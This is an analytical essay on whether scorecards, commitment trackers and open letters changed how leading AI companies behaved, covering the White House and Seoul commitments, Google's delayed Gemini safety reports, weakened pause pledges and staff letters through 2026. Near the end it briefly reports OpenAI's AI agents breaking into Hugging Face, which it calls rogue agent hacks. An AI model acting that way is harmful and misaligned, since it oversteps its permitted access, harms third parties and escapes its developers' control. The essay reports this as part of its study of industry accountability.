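Agreement between scorecards is weaker confirmation when their raters rely on the same documents. Anthropic does better than the other leading laboratories on both the Transparency Index and the AI Safety Index, and xAI and Mistral do badly on both, but both sets of raters read many of the same model cards and policies. If Anthropic were better at writing documents than at following them, it would still score higher on both.

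The main exceptions are in the AI Safety Index's domain of current harms, where four of the nine indicators come from safety tests that outside researchers ran on the models, much as Buolamwini and Gebru ran theirs. The experts still warned that a model could pass these tests and do serious harm in use.

Most dangerous failures are much harder for outsiders to test for. Thieves who stole a powerful model's weights could remove its safeguards, so a company's ability to keep them out matters a great deal. The Transparency Index gives a point to companies that describe their protections against theft, so a company that has barely implemented its protections can get the same point as one that could stop a foreign intelligence service. The Future of Life Institute doesn't try to grade those protections, because companies rarely publish enough about them.

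## What checks of company promises show

Scorecards measure companies against standards the raters chose. Other researchers and watchdogs have checked whether companies kept their own promises. Companies should find these checks harder to dispute, but many of the promises are so vague that a checker first has to decide what would count as keeping them.

### Turning promises into yes-or-no questions

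Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on the eight White House commitments of 2023. They divided the commitments into 30 indicators, each taken from a phrase in the original text, and gave every company a one or a zero on each, for a total of 480 scores.

One commitment, for example, includes "empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with harmful uses of a product. Almost any company could say it does that. Wang and colleagues required a company to publicly identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act on risks, and only Google and Inflection earned the point.

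Wang and colleagues used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or news reports. Two of them scored every indicator separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements (76%), and the whole group then settled the rest. They attribute much of the disagreement to the ambiguous wording of the commitments. Raters for the first edition of the Transparency Index agreed about 85% of the time.

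They also had to decide how generously to score. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Salesforce claimed credit for paying outsiders who report security flaws, but got no point because it didn't say the scheme covered its AI systems.

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple came last with four (13%).

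| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarking and similar marks | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% |
| Model-weight security | 23% |

The paper's abstract gives a lower figure for model-weight security, 17%. The difference comes from Palantir, a data-analysis company. The detailed results give it all three points for weight security, but the text lists it among the 11 companies with none.

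Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking, many of them because they don't make the audio or image models that the commitment covers. Without the four watermarking indicators, the overall average would fall from 53% to 47%.

### What a zero means

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its promise, which does not show that the company broke it. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company with a zero for weight security may guard its weights well without saying publicly how, or it may have few weights to guard because it mostly uses other companies' models.

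A score of one can also mislead. All 16 companies earned a point for joining a forum on AI safety because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Wang and colleagues found it unclear whether members used the consortium to share any information about risks.

The zeros for public reporting are more damaging, because the companies had promised to publish. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earned the point for publishing safety evaluations. Some of the other 11 may have an excuse. When eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed the wording to cover only models more powerful than the signatory's best existing model. A company that hadn't released a more powerful model since then had nothing to report.

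The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, and the eight that joined two months later averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something before the cutoff, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already matched the commitments better. If they are right, some of the high scores reflect which companies the White House invited first.

The study can't show whether signing changed a company's behaviour, because it has no scores from before July 2023. It also can't show that tracking works, because it was published after the period it measured. Researchers could repeat the 480 judgements to see whether companies improved once they knew their scores, but they would have to separate the effect of the study from that of new laws. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies should instead publish what they have done about each commitment six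 months after making it. Anthropic already has a web page that matches its promises to its actions, although the company decides what counts as a match.

### Who asks the question

In February 2024, 27 AI and social media companies signed an accord in Munich against deceptive AI content in elections. A year later, the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, checked their progress in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). It used three sets of reports from the companies: replies to Senator Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee; updates for the accord's website; and replies to the center's own questions.

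About 85% of the companies gave Senator Warner some information, but only 12 of the 27 (44%) answered the Brennan Center. Companies may take a senator more seriously because he can help pass a law. The two response rates aren't directly comparable, because Warner wrote before the American election, while the Brennan Center wrote after it and asked for information beyond what companies had already provided. Still, fewer than half of the companies posted an update on the accord's own website, so they weren't willing to report to just anyone.

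The companies that replied to Warner addressed only 75% of their commitments on average. X told him that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but described no specific measures. Google gave details that an outsider could check, such as a €25 million contribution to a fund for fact-checkers. The Brennan Center accepted the companies' claims without verifying them, so its ratings measure what companies were willing to report, and a company that exaggerated could have received a good rating.

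### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments were easier to check because each company had to publish a safety framework by 10 February 2025. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) announced the results of its Seoul Commitment Tracker, which graded the 16 original signatories. Ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Six got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-.

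Other counts are higher because they require only that a document exists. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list by a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, included ten of the original signatories in March 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The Midas Project judged that only six companies had met the promise in full, so about four had published something it considered incomplete. It also found every company's risk thresholds vague.

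The deadline probably had some effect, because Meta published its first framework and Google revised its own in the week or so before the Paris summit. The tracker's effect is much harder to establish, because the companies had made the promise to two governments and expected to face them in Paris.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted 12 companies with published policies. One of them, Magic, joined the commitments later, so at least five of the original 16 companies still had no published policy that METR counted.

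xAI met the deadline only in form. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, its February document was a draft made up largely of placeholders. The company published a more complete version in August, six months late. The tracker made the delay easy to see, but there is no evidence that it made the delay any shorter.

### Following the rules afterwards

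The Midas Project's Watchtower also records apparent violations of companies' policies. Gallagher, who writes for the group, reports that xAI made an unusually precise promise in its August framework not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding.

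xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. The company may have worked to bring the model under its limit, which would be a small success for a published number. But a model that lies 49% of the time isn't much more honest than one that lies 51% of the time, and a company that wants to pass can concentrate on the test.

In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked for new evaluations, Google said that those for Gemini 3 Pro applied, then added that further tests had confirmed the update was safe to release.

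On 19 February, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along, which would mean that users had a new frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to an evaluation of the old one. This is plausible given the dates, but Google hadn't confirmed it. A similar dispute over whether OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex had triggered a rule in the company's own framework also depended on wording.

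In all these disputes, the company argued about which product or circumstances its promise covered. Neither side could appeal to an independent judge. Watchtower can record both versions, but readers have to decide between them, and most won't have read the framework.

The commitments of 2023 and 2024 mainly concern models. They barely cover agents, which companies increasingly sell and which use a model to carry out tasks such as browsing the web or making purchases. The AI Agent Index examined 30 leading agents using information available up to the end of 2025. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that developers had published an agent-specific system card for only four: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers disclosed no results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30.

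Many developers had documented only the underlying model, which isn't enough because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions. A tracker that checked only for model cards could report that a company had kept its promise even though the product customers used had no safety report.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which made the four documented agents, had all promised to publish reports on their models. The habit of reporting may have carried over to their agents. But these companies also have some of the largest safety teams in the industry, so they might have written the agents' cards without those promises.

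### The missing Gemini report

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro is a good case for judging the effect of outside pressure because the dates are unusually clear. In *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) argued that the model almost certainly fell under the White House commitments, since Google advertised that the model led common benchmarks by "meaningful margins". TIME later reconstructed much of what followed.

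| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card |
| 2 April | Google tells Fortune that a report is "forthcoming" |
| 3 April | A Google executive tells TechCrunch that the release is "experimental" and that a card will come with the production launch |
| 9 April | Fortune reports that the card is still missing |
| 16 April | Google publishes a short card, 22 days after the release |
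| 28 April | Google adds a 17-page document with details of specific safety tests |
| Late June | Google publishes a longer report |
| 29 August | PauseAI UK releases a letter from 60 British parliamentarians, and Google replies that it is keeping its commitments |

Google's defence relied heavily on calling the model "experimental". Days before the executive used that word, the company had made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

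Early criticism may have led Google to publish the first card sooner. Transformer, a newsletter, complained soon after the release that Google's announcement didn't mention safety, and Fortune's reporters kept asking for the report. Google then published the card while it still called the model a preview, which was earlier than the executive had suggested. However, OpenAI also took 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool that year, so three weeks may have been the usual delay when such companies released a product before finishing its safety documentation.

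Google announced the fuller document of 28 April before the criticism it appears to answer. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised more reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". The day after the card came out, Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, had called it "meager". His complaint came too late to have caused the plan, although it may have led Google to carry it out sooner.

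The August letter more plausibly produced new information. In April, Google had ignored Fortune's questions about whether the British or American government had tested the model, and the document of 28 April didn't name its outside testers. When TIME covered the letter, Google said it had given the model to Britain's AI Security Institute and to experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also said the institute had received the model only after the model's release. Testing that late can't inform the decision to release a model, though it can still lead to fixes.

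The parliamentarians didn't get the policy changes they wanted. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), they asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, set a timetable for future safety reports, and name the outside testers of every release along with the dates of their tests. In reply, Google defended its existing process and announced no new commitment.

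Google seems to have become more punctual. Google DeepMind's public list, *Model cards*, dates the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 19 February 2026, the day Gallagher says the model came out. The embarrassment of 2025 may have contributed, but so may California's transparency law, which had taken effect the month before. The Deep Think dispute suggests that publishing a card promptly for each named model won't help much if a company can release a large improvement under an older model's name.

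The pressure probably got some documents published sooner and made Google name its testers. Nothing in the record shows that it changed how Google tested the model or when it released it. PauseAI UK's director said the group had focused on Google partly because DeepMind is based in London. Google, the letter's target, wasn't the worst offender, since xAI had still published no safety report for Grok 4, which it released in July.

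### How the pause pledges changed

A company loses little by publishing a safety report late. Keeping a pledge to stop development could lose it its place among the leading developers, so such a pledge is a much harder test of whether public promises bind companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all made one in Seoul, but by the summer of 2026 all four had weakened or dropped their promises to pause even if competitors did not. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers said some now made a pause depend on what competitors did, and the institute said industry leaders had retreated "despite calling publicly for a pause".

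Anthropic made the clearest change. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company's earlier policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. Firstpost quotes the policy's commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of new models if the safeguards weren't ready.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The policy says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

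The two lists differ most for the most capable systems. If AI could do the work of top research teams, Anthropic thinks every developer should have to make a strong argument that neither a hostile state nor a malicious employee could use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development and tests of its models' behaviour, but does not guarantee that these will be enough. It describes the goals in a new safety roadmap as public goals, "not hard commitments".

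The other companies had already made some of their commitments conditional. Google said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In its framework that month, Meta promised to secure its most dangerous models against theft only as far as was technically feasible and "commercially practicable". In April 2025, Kahn and Nolan reported, OpenAI said it would consider releasing a model that posed a "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one.

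Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for its change. First, test results were often too unclear to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Second, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

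Anthropic's executives put more weight on competition. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

### Why the pledges weakened

Tracking may have failed, since all four companies retreated while outsiders were watching them. The public penalty was also tiny. Anthropic's score on the AI Safety Index barely moved after it dropped the pledge, and it stayed in first place. Improvements elsewhere may have hidden a larger deduction, but a company worried about its score would have learned that it could abandon its most demanding promise and keep its rank.

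Yet Anthropic announced the change and explained it at length, as the Seoul commitments required, when it could have left the old policy on its website and ignored it. This suggests that breaking a promise had some consequences for the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued that officially dropping the commitments showed more integrity than silently breaking them later. Tracking may have helped deter Anthropic from breaking them silently, though its staff and its own principles could have had the same effect.

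Scrutiny may have made precise promises too burdensome for companies. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to Gallagher. Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had given in to that pressure. But the pressure is a real danger for campaigners, because people running a test have a reason to prefer a reassuring result if a worrying one can trigger a ruinous delay.

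Anthropic's response to the California law, which requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, also fits this explanation. Gallagher reports that just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance document with vaguer terms than its voluntary policy and no binding safeguards. Anthropic says it wanted to keep the voluntary policy focused on its central measures and address legal requirements separately. That may be true, but a company also has an obvious reason to promise less in a document that a regulator can enforce.

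Still, a company that mainly wanted to escape scrutiny would probably not have volunteered for more. In Version 3.0, Anthropic promises to report publicly on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. Frameworks also survived across the industry, with twelve companies publishing or updating one in 2025. The pressure Karnofsky described came mostly from the prospect of slowing down while competitors kept building, which would have worried Anthropic even if nobody had been tracking its promises.

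Competition therefore explains more of what happened. Companies competing with each other would keep promises that are easy to keep, drop those that could put them behind, and add conditions about their rivals. Google published its model cards more promptly while the pause pledges weakened, even though outsiders were watching both. The timing also fits, since Google added its condition about other developers before the Seoul tracker published its grades.

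Competition is also a flattering excuse, because it lets a company blame its rivals for its own decision. It doesn't make every pause impossible. Nine months after giving up its pledge, Anthropic delayed its next main training run, though no policy required it to. Its earlier promise had also changed what it did. By Anthropic's account, it developed better filters against chemical and biological weapons misuse to meet the requirements of its old policy, and it put the full set of safeguards in place in May 2025 at reasonable cost. The promise seems to have worked where it was practical for Anthropic to keep it.

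This suggests that a promise conditional on what other developers do might last longer. In Version 3.0, Anthropic commits to following the industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same, much as AI Lab Watch had proposed. To check such a promise, a tracker would also have to record what the other developers were doing, because otherwise nobody outside Anthropic could tell when the promise had come into force.

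## What open letters achieved

A tracker can hold a company only to its promises. People who write an open letter can ask for anything, but a company that hasn't agreed to their request can ignore it without breaking its word. To judge what a letter achieved, it helps to know who signed it, what they asked for, what the company or government then did, and what else could explain those actions.

| Letter | Who signed | Request | What followed | What else could explain it |
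|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google staff, 2018 | Over 3,000 employees | Cancel a military contract and never build warfare technology | Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI weapons, but dropped the promise in 2025 | Resignations and leaks |
| Six-month pause, 2023 | Researchers and executives, few from leading labs | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 | No leading lab paused, but politicians took more interest in AI | The success of ChatGPT |
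| Right to Warn, 2024 | 13 current and former lab employees | Protect staff who raise concerns | Some new policies and a California law | An earlier scandal at OpenAI |
| Superintelligence Statement, 2025 | Scientists, politicians and celebrities | Ban superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | No ban | – |
| Lab employees on pacing, 2026 | Staff and leaders of the leading labs | US support for tools to slow AI development | Heads of four labs endorsed slowing down, and Anthropic delayed a training run | AI break-ins, political pressure and leaders who already agreed |

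### Google's drone contract

In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology".

The signatories got much of what they asked for within about two months. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company wouldn't renew the contract when it expired the following year. A week later Google published AI principles in which it promised not to build weapons, though it said it would keep working with the armed forces in other areas.

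Of the five letters, this one is the most likely to have changed what a company did, partly because Google needed the people who signed it. About a dozen employees resigned over the contract and others leaked internal emails, so it is impossible to separate the letter's effect from that of the wider staff revolt. The concession also cost Google fairly little, since the contract was tiny by its standards, although the leaked emails showed that executives expected it to grow. The Pentagon continued Project Maven with other contractors.

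In February 2025, less than seven years after making its promise, Google removed the list of AI uses it had ruled out, including weapons. Two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, pointed to global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. Employees seemed to have less leverage by then, since Google had fired dozens of them in 2024 after sit-ins over a cloud contract with Israel. In their 2026 letter, Google and OpenAI staff urged limits on military AI, partly to regain what Google's employees had won in 2018.

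### The six-month pause

The signatories of the March 2023 letter included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Elon Musk. They said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories wouldn't pause voluntarily. No leading laboratory paused, and no government imposed one. Musk had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter came out.

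In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. He wasn't agreeing to the letter's request, though someone who looked only at OpenAI's training schedule might have counted this as a partial success. He complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed.

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used interviews and questionnaires to ask 37 of the experts who signed the open letter calling for a pause why they had done so. Many neither expected nor advocated a pause, and many were not mainly worried about AI threatening humanity's survival, but all believed that companies were developing and releasing advanced AI dangerously fast.

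Some of the experts wanted to give developers who already favoured caution a public reason to slow down, though others thought the companies were too ambitious to slow down. Some wanted regulators to act faster. Others wanted the public to understand more accurately what AI could do, since they thought people saw it as either a miracle or a menace. The experts disagreed about how much to regulate AI, but none wanted to leave it entirely to the market.

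Thirty-seven experts can't represent the tens of thousands of people who signed the letter, and the two students interviewed them after it came out. By then it was becoming obvious that no laboratory would pause, which gave the experts a reason to say they had never expected a pause. Even so, the interviews show why it is risky to treat a long list of names as support for everything in a letter.

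The letter did better at attracting attention. In early May the White House called in the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Later that month Altman asked the Senate to regulate AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The letter had made it more respectable to talk about slowing down. However, politicians would have been asking about AI that spring even without the letter, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 only eight days before it and millions of people were already using ChatGPT.

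Critics thought the attention did harm. Timnit Gebru, who had co-written *Gender Shades*, and three colleagues argued that the letter exaggerated what AI could do and distracted people from harms it was already causing, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. On this view, the letter gave AI companies free advertising by making their products sound powerful enough to threaten civilisation.

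The criticism fits the one-sentence statement of May better than the March letter. Company heads signed the statement, which described their technology as immensely powerful and asked nothing specific of them, but they did not sign the letter, which asked them to stop work. The letter may have both encouraged politicians to act and made AI companies look more impressive, and there is no good measure of which effect was larger.

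In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive made a different objection, which was that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the extra time. He said the models were too weak to cheat or deceive in significant ways, so studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Amodei is not a neutral judge, since he runs one of the companies that the signatories wanted to stop. But he linked to the letter more than three years later as an early example of the idea he was now defending, and few campaigns that fail to get what they ask for are remembered that long.

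### The right to warn

In June 2024, 13 people signed a much more specific letter, called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and two had worked or still worked at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to do four things:

- stop using contracts to prevent staff from criticising the company over risks
- let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation
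- support a culture of open criticism
- not punish staff who go public after other routes have failed

OpenAI had conceded much of the first demand before the letter appeared, so the letter can't have caused that change. In May the news site Vox revealed that departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI apologised and began releasing former staff from these agreements. Some of the same people were behind both the scandal and the letter, including Daniel Kokotajlo, a signatory of the letter who had refused to sign such an agreement.

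The second demand also did fairly well. OpenAI later published its whistleblowing policy, and California now requires an anonymous internal reporting channel. The letter may have helped, but an earlier California bill included whistleblower protections four months before the letter came out.

The signatories made the least progress on the fourth demand, which would have taken the most control away from companies. The California law protects employees who report concerns to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but not those who take them to a newspaper.

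### A ban on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter, asked for much more in October 2025. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing AI that exceeds human abilities in every area. The ban would stay in place until scientists broadly agreed that such AI would be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supported building it.

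More than 100,000 people eventually signed, including Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. Such a mixed list would make it hard for politicians to dismiss the idea as belonging to one party. But no head of a leading AI company signed, and the companies continued their development work.

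Eleven months later, banning the most advanced AI had become a proposal in Congress. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) described Senator Bernie Sanders's push to force a pause and outlaw such systems as the extreme alternative to the industry's own plans. Berkowitz wrote that publicly putting safety first might be the companies' only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

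The statement could have contributed to that through what social scientists call a radical flank effect, in which an extreme demand makes a moderate one look more acceptable. But nobody has shown that the statement influenced Sanders or the companies, and by September 2026 there were more obvious reasons for alarm.

### A letter from inside the labs

On 28 July 2026, staff at the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). A copy of the list from that day (akrolsmir, 2026) has 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories. The total later reached 1,386. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

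In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted a rough count of early signatures, compared with staff numbers on LinkedIn: 546 at Anthropic (9.8% of staff), 350 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 at Google, including DeepMind (1.9%). Musk's company was the only conspicuous absence. Mowshowitz noted that a much larger share of the best-known researchers had signed.

The 2026 signatories wanted the US government to back international work on the tools and rules needed to deliberately slow automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They could at least slow the leading laboratories down, whereas the people who had asked those laboratories to stop in 2023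 had no power to stop them.

The mild wording attracted signatures. Mowshowitz thought the organisers had asked for about as much as they could while still getting these signatories. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, thought they had asked for too little. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin a joint statement by saying how much the bridge could improve commutes.

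OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours. They had little reason not to, since it committed them to nothing. Axios reported that Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so the letter is hard to describe as outside pressure on OpenAI. Meta was more divided. On the day its chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that other laboratories' talk about AI was full of "doom", according to The Next Web.

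The American government has done little of what the signatories asked. The White House accord that followed in September covers monitoring and audits, but none of its four layers of control provides a way to slow the whole industry. The closest thing to the international effort they wanted is probably a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive praised the White House for its steps to set one up. A hotline could help build trust, but neither country could use it to check whether the other had slowed down.

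The government had also begun intervening before the letter. Nolan reported that earlier that summer, export controls had led Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of another model.

### Companies sign letters too

Four days before the employees' letter, a group of companies published their own, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership." Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports that Microsoft led the work on it and that 235 companies signed it, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) instead credits Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, with recruiting the prominent signatories.

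These companies wanted the government to support models whose weights anyone can download. They argued that closed models can also fail or be breached, sometimes in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few providers makes the damage worse. They also defended distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Willison read the letter as an attempt to prevent restrictions justified on safety grounds.

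Anthropic didn't sign. Three days later, it said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, but it called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. Each side had a commercial interest in its position. Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who wants to run an open model, while Anthropic sells access to closed models that competitors could copy through distillation.

OpenAI signed the companies' letter and endorsed the employees' letter. The two positions don't strictly contradict, but it would be difficult to slow down a technology whose most powerful versions anyone could download. OpenAI could support both because neither letter required it to do anything. If the government doesn't restrict open models, it will be very hard to tell whether the companies' letter made a difference, since Nvidia and Microsoft have many other, less public ways to lobby.

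Rival companies sometimes sign open letters together. *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in June the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft AI asked Congress for more safeguards against people using AI to make biological weapons. Outside groups usually publish letters to embarrass a company into acting, whereas a company that signs one is often lobbying for rules. Readers can reasonably ask how much of what the company wants it could already do by itself.

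### From the letter to the November delay

Four months after the employees' letter, Anthropic announced that it had delayed a major training run. A lot else happened around that time, so the letter may not have caused the delay, though a supporter could easily believe it did.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development |
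| 21 July | OpenAI reveals that its AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face |
| 28 July | Employees publish their letter |
| 14 August | Anthropic says its safeguards make a pause unnecessary |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it is pausing some training |
| Early September | Anthropic reveals that it paused some training for several weeks |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower development, and Musk, Altman and Hassabis agree |
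| 29 September | Six executives sign the White House accord |
| 30 November | Anthropic says it has delayed its next training run by at least six weeks |

*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that some people in the industry credited the letter with the summer pauses. Roon, an OpenAI employee who posts under that name and had signed the letter, asked, "Pacing the frontier success story?" But he added that next time the companies should act before an AI system got out of control, which suggests that the incidents had prompted them to pause.

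The dates also give reason to doubt that the letter caused OpenAI's pause. The day after the letter appeared, Mowshowitz mentioned a podcast in which Altman said OpenAI had already paused at least some of its work. Axios reported that Altman also said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause training. When OpenAI announced its August pause, it cited the breach and signs that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities, according to mtslive in *OpenAI Paces the Frontier*. That pause lasted two weeks, and Astra was on sale soon afterwards.

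Anthropic linked its plans to the letter more directly. When it disclosed its own summer pause, it said that senior leaders and many employees had signed the letter, and it promised to explain soon how it would contribute to coordinated pacing. Amodei's September essay followed within two weeks, borrowing the letter's title and linking to it. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, a change that outsiders could confirm with the evaluators.

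Yet Amodei gave two other reasons for deciding to slow down. He said that AI was improving much faster because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face breach showed what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. Nearly eight weeks before the letter, Anthropic had also called for a way to pause. Amodei and his colleagues may have signed the letter because they already agreed with it, in which case their existing beliefs would also explain the delay.

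A change of mind would be better evidence of influence, and the closest example is Musk. His company was missing from the employees' letter, but Berkowitz reported that he endorsed Amodei's essay about an hour after it came out. However, he had already signed the call for a pause in 2023, and by September 2026 he had also seen the break-ins and the growing interest in Congress.

Politics probably had some effect too. The midterm elections were 51 days away when the four leaders spoke out, and legislators were looking for ways to crack down on AI. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, everyone would know they only wanted rules that suited them. In his November essay, Amodei proposed a law to regulate the most advanced AI and presented Anthropic's voluntary measures "as a demonstration of our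 belief in these principles". The delay may have had other purposes, but it gave him an answer to Sacks and made his proposal more credible.

Amodei said no incident or suspected incident had caused the November delay. That rules out a new emergency as the cause, but the July breach may still have contributed, since it had already persuaded him that the industry needed to slow down.

The letter may have mattered more inside the companies. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety non-profit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without its August pause. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and hundreds of signatures from worried colleagues would have made the risk of further departures harder for executives to ignore. Anthropic's leaders, though, probably didn't need a petition to learn what their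 own staff thought.

The letter also gave rivals something they could agree on. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he had signed because it helped establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. That knowledge is valuable in a stag hunt, where each company will slow down only if it expects the others to. By August all the leading companies had adopted the word "pacing", which Axios called more anodyne than the alternatives. This change in language is the easiest effect to trace to the letter. The breach and the faster progress explain better than the letter does why anyone stopped training.

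The delay goes against part of the letter, whose signatories said companies were under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Firstpost reported in February that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, had thought stopping wouldn't help anyone. Kaplan signed the letter in July, and by the end of November his company had slowed down without an agreement.

### What six weeks bought

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a non-profit, estimated that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Every two or three weeks of delay would therefore postpone them by about one day.

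The estimate is low largely because Anthropic delayed only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Its staff can continue other research during the delay, and the eventual model can benefit from any improved methods. The forecasters thought their figure was slightly too low, which is notable because they would prefer a complete pause in AI research and have no reason to favor Anthropic's critics or its admirers.

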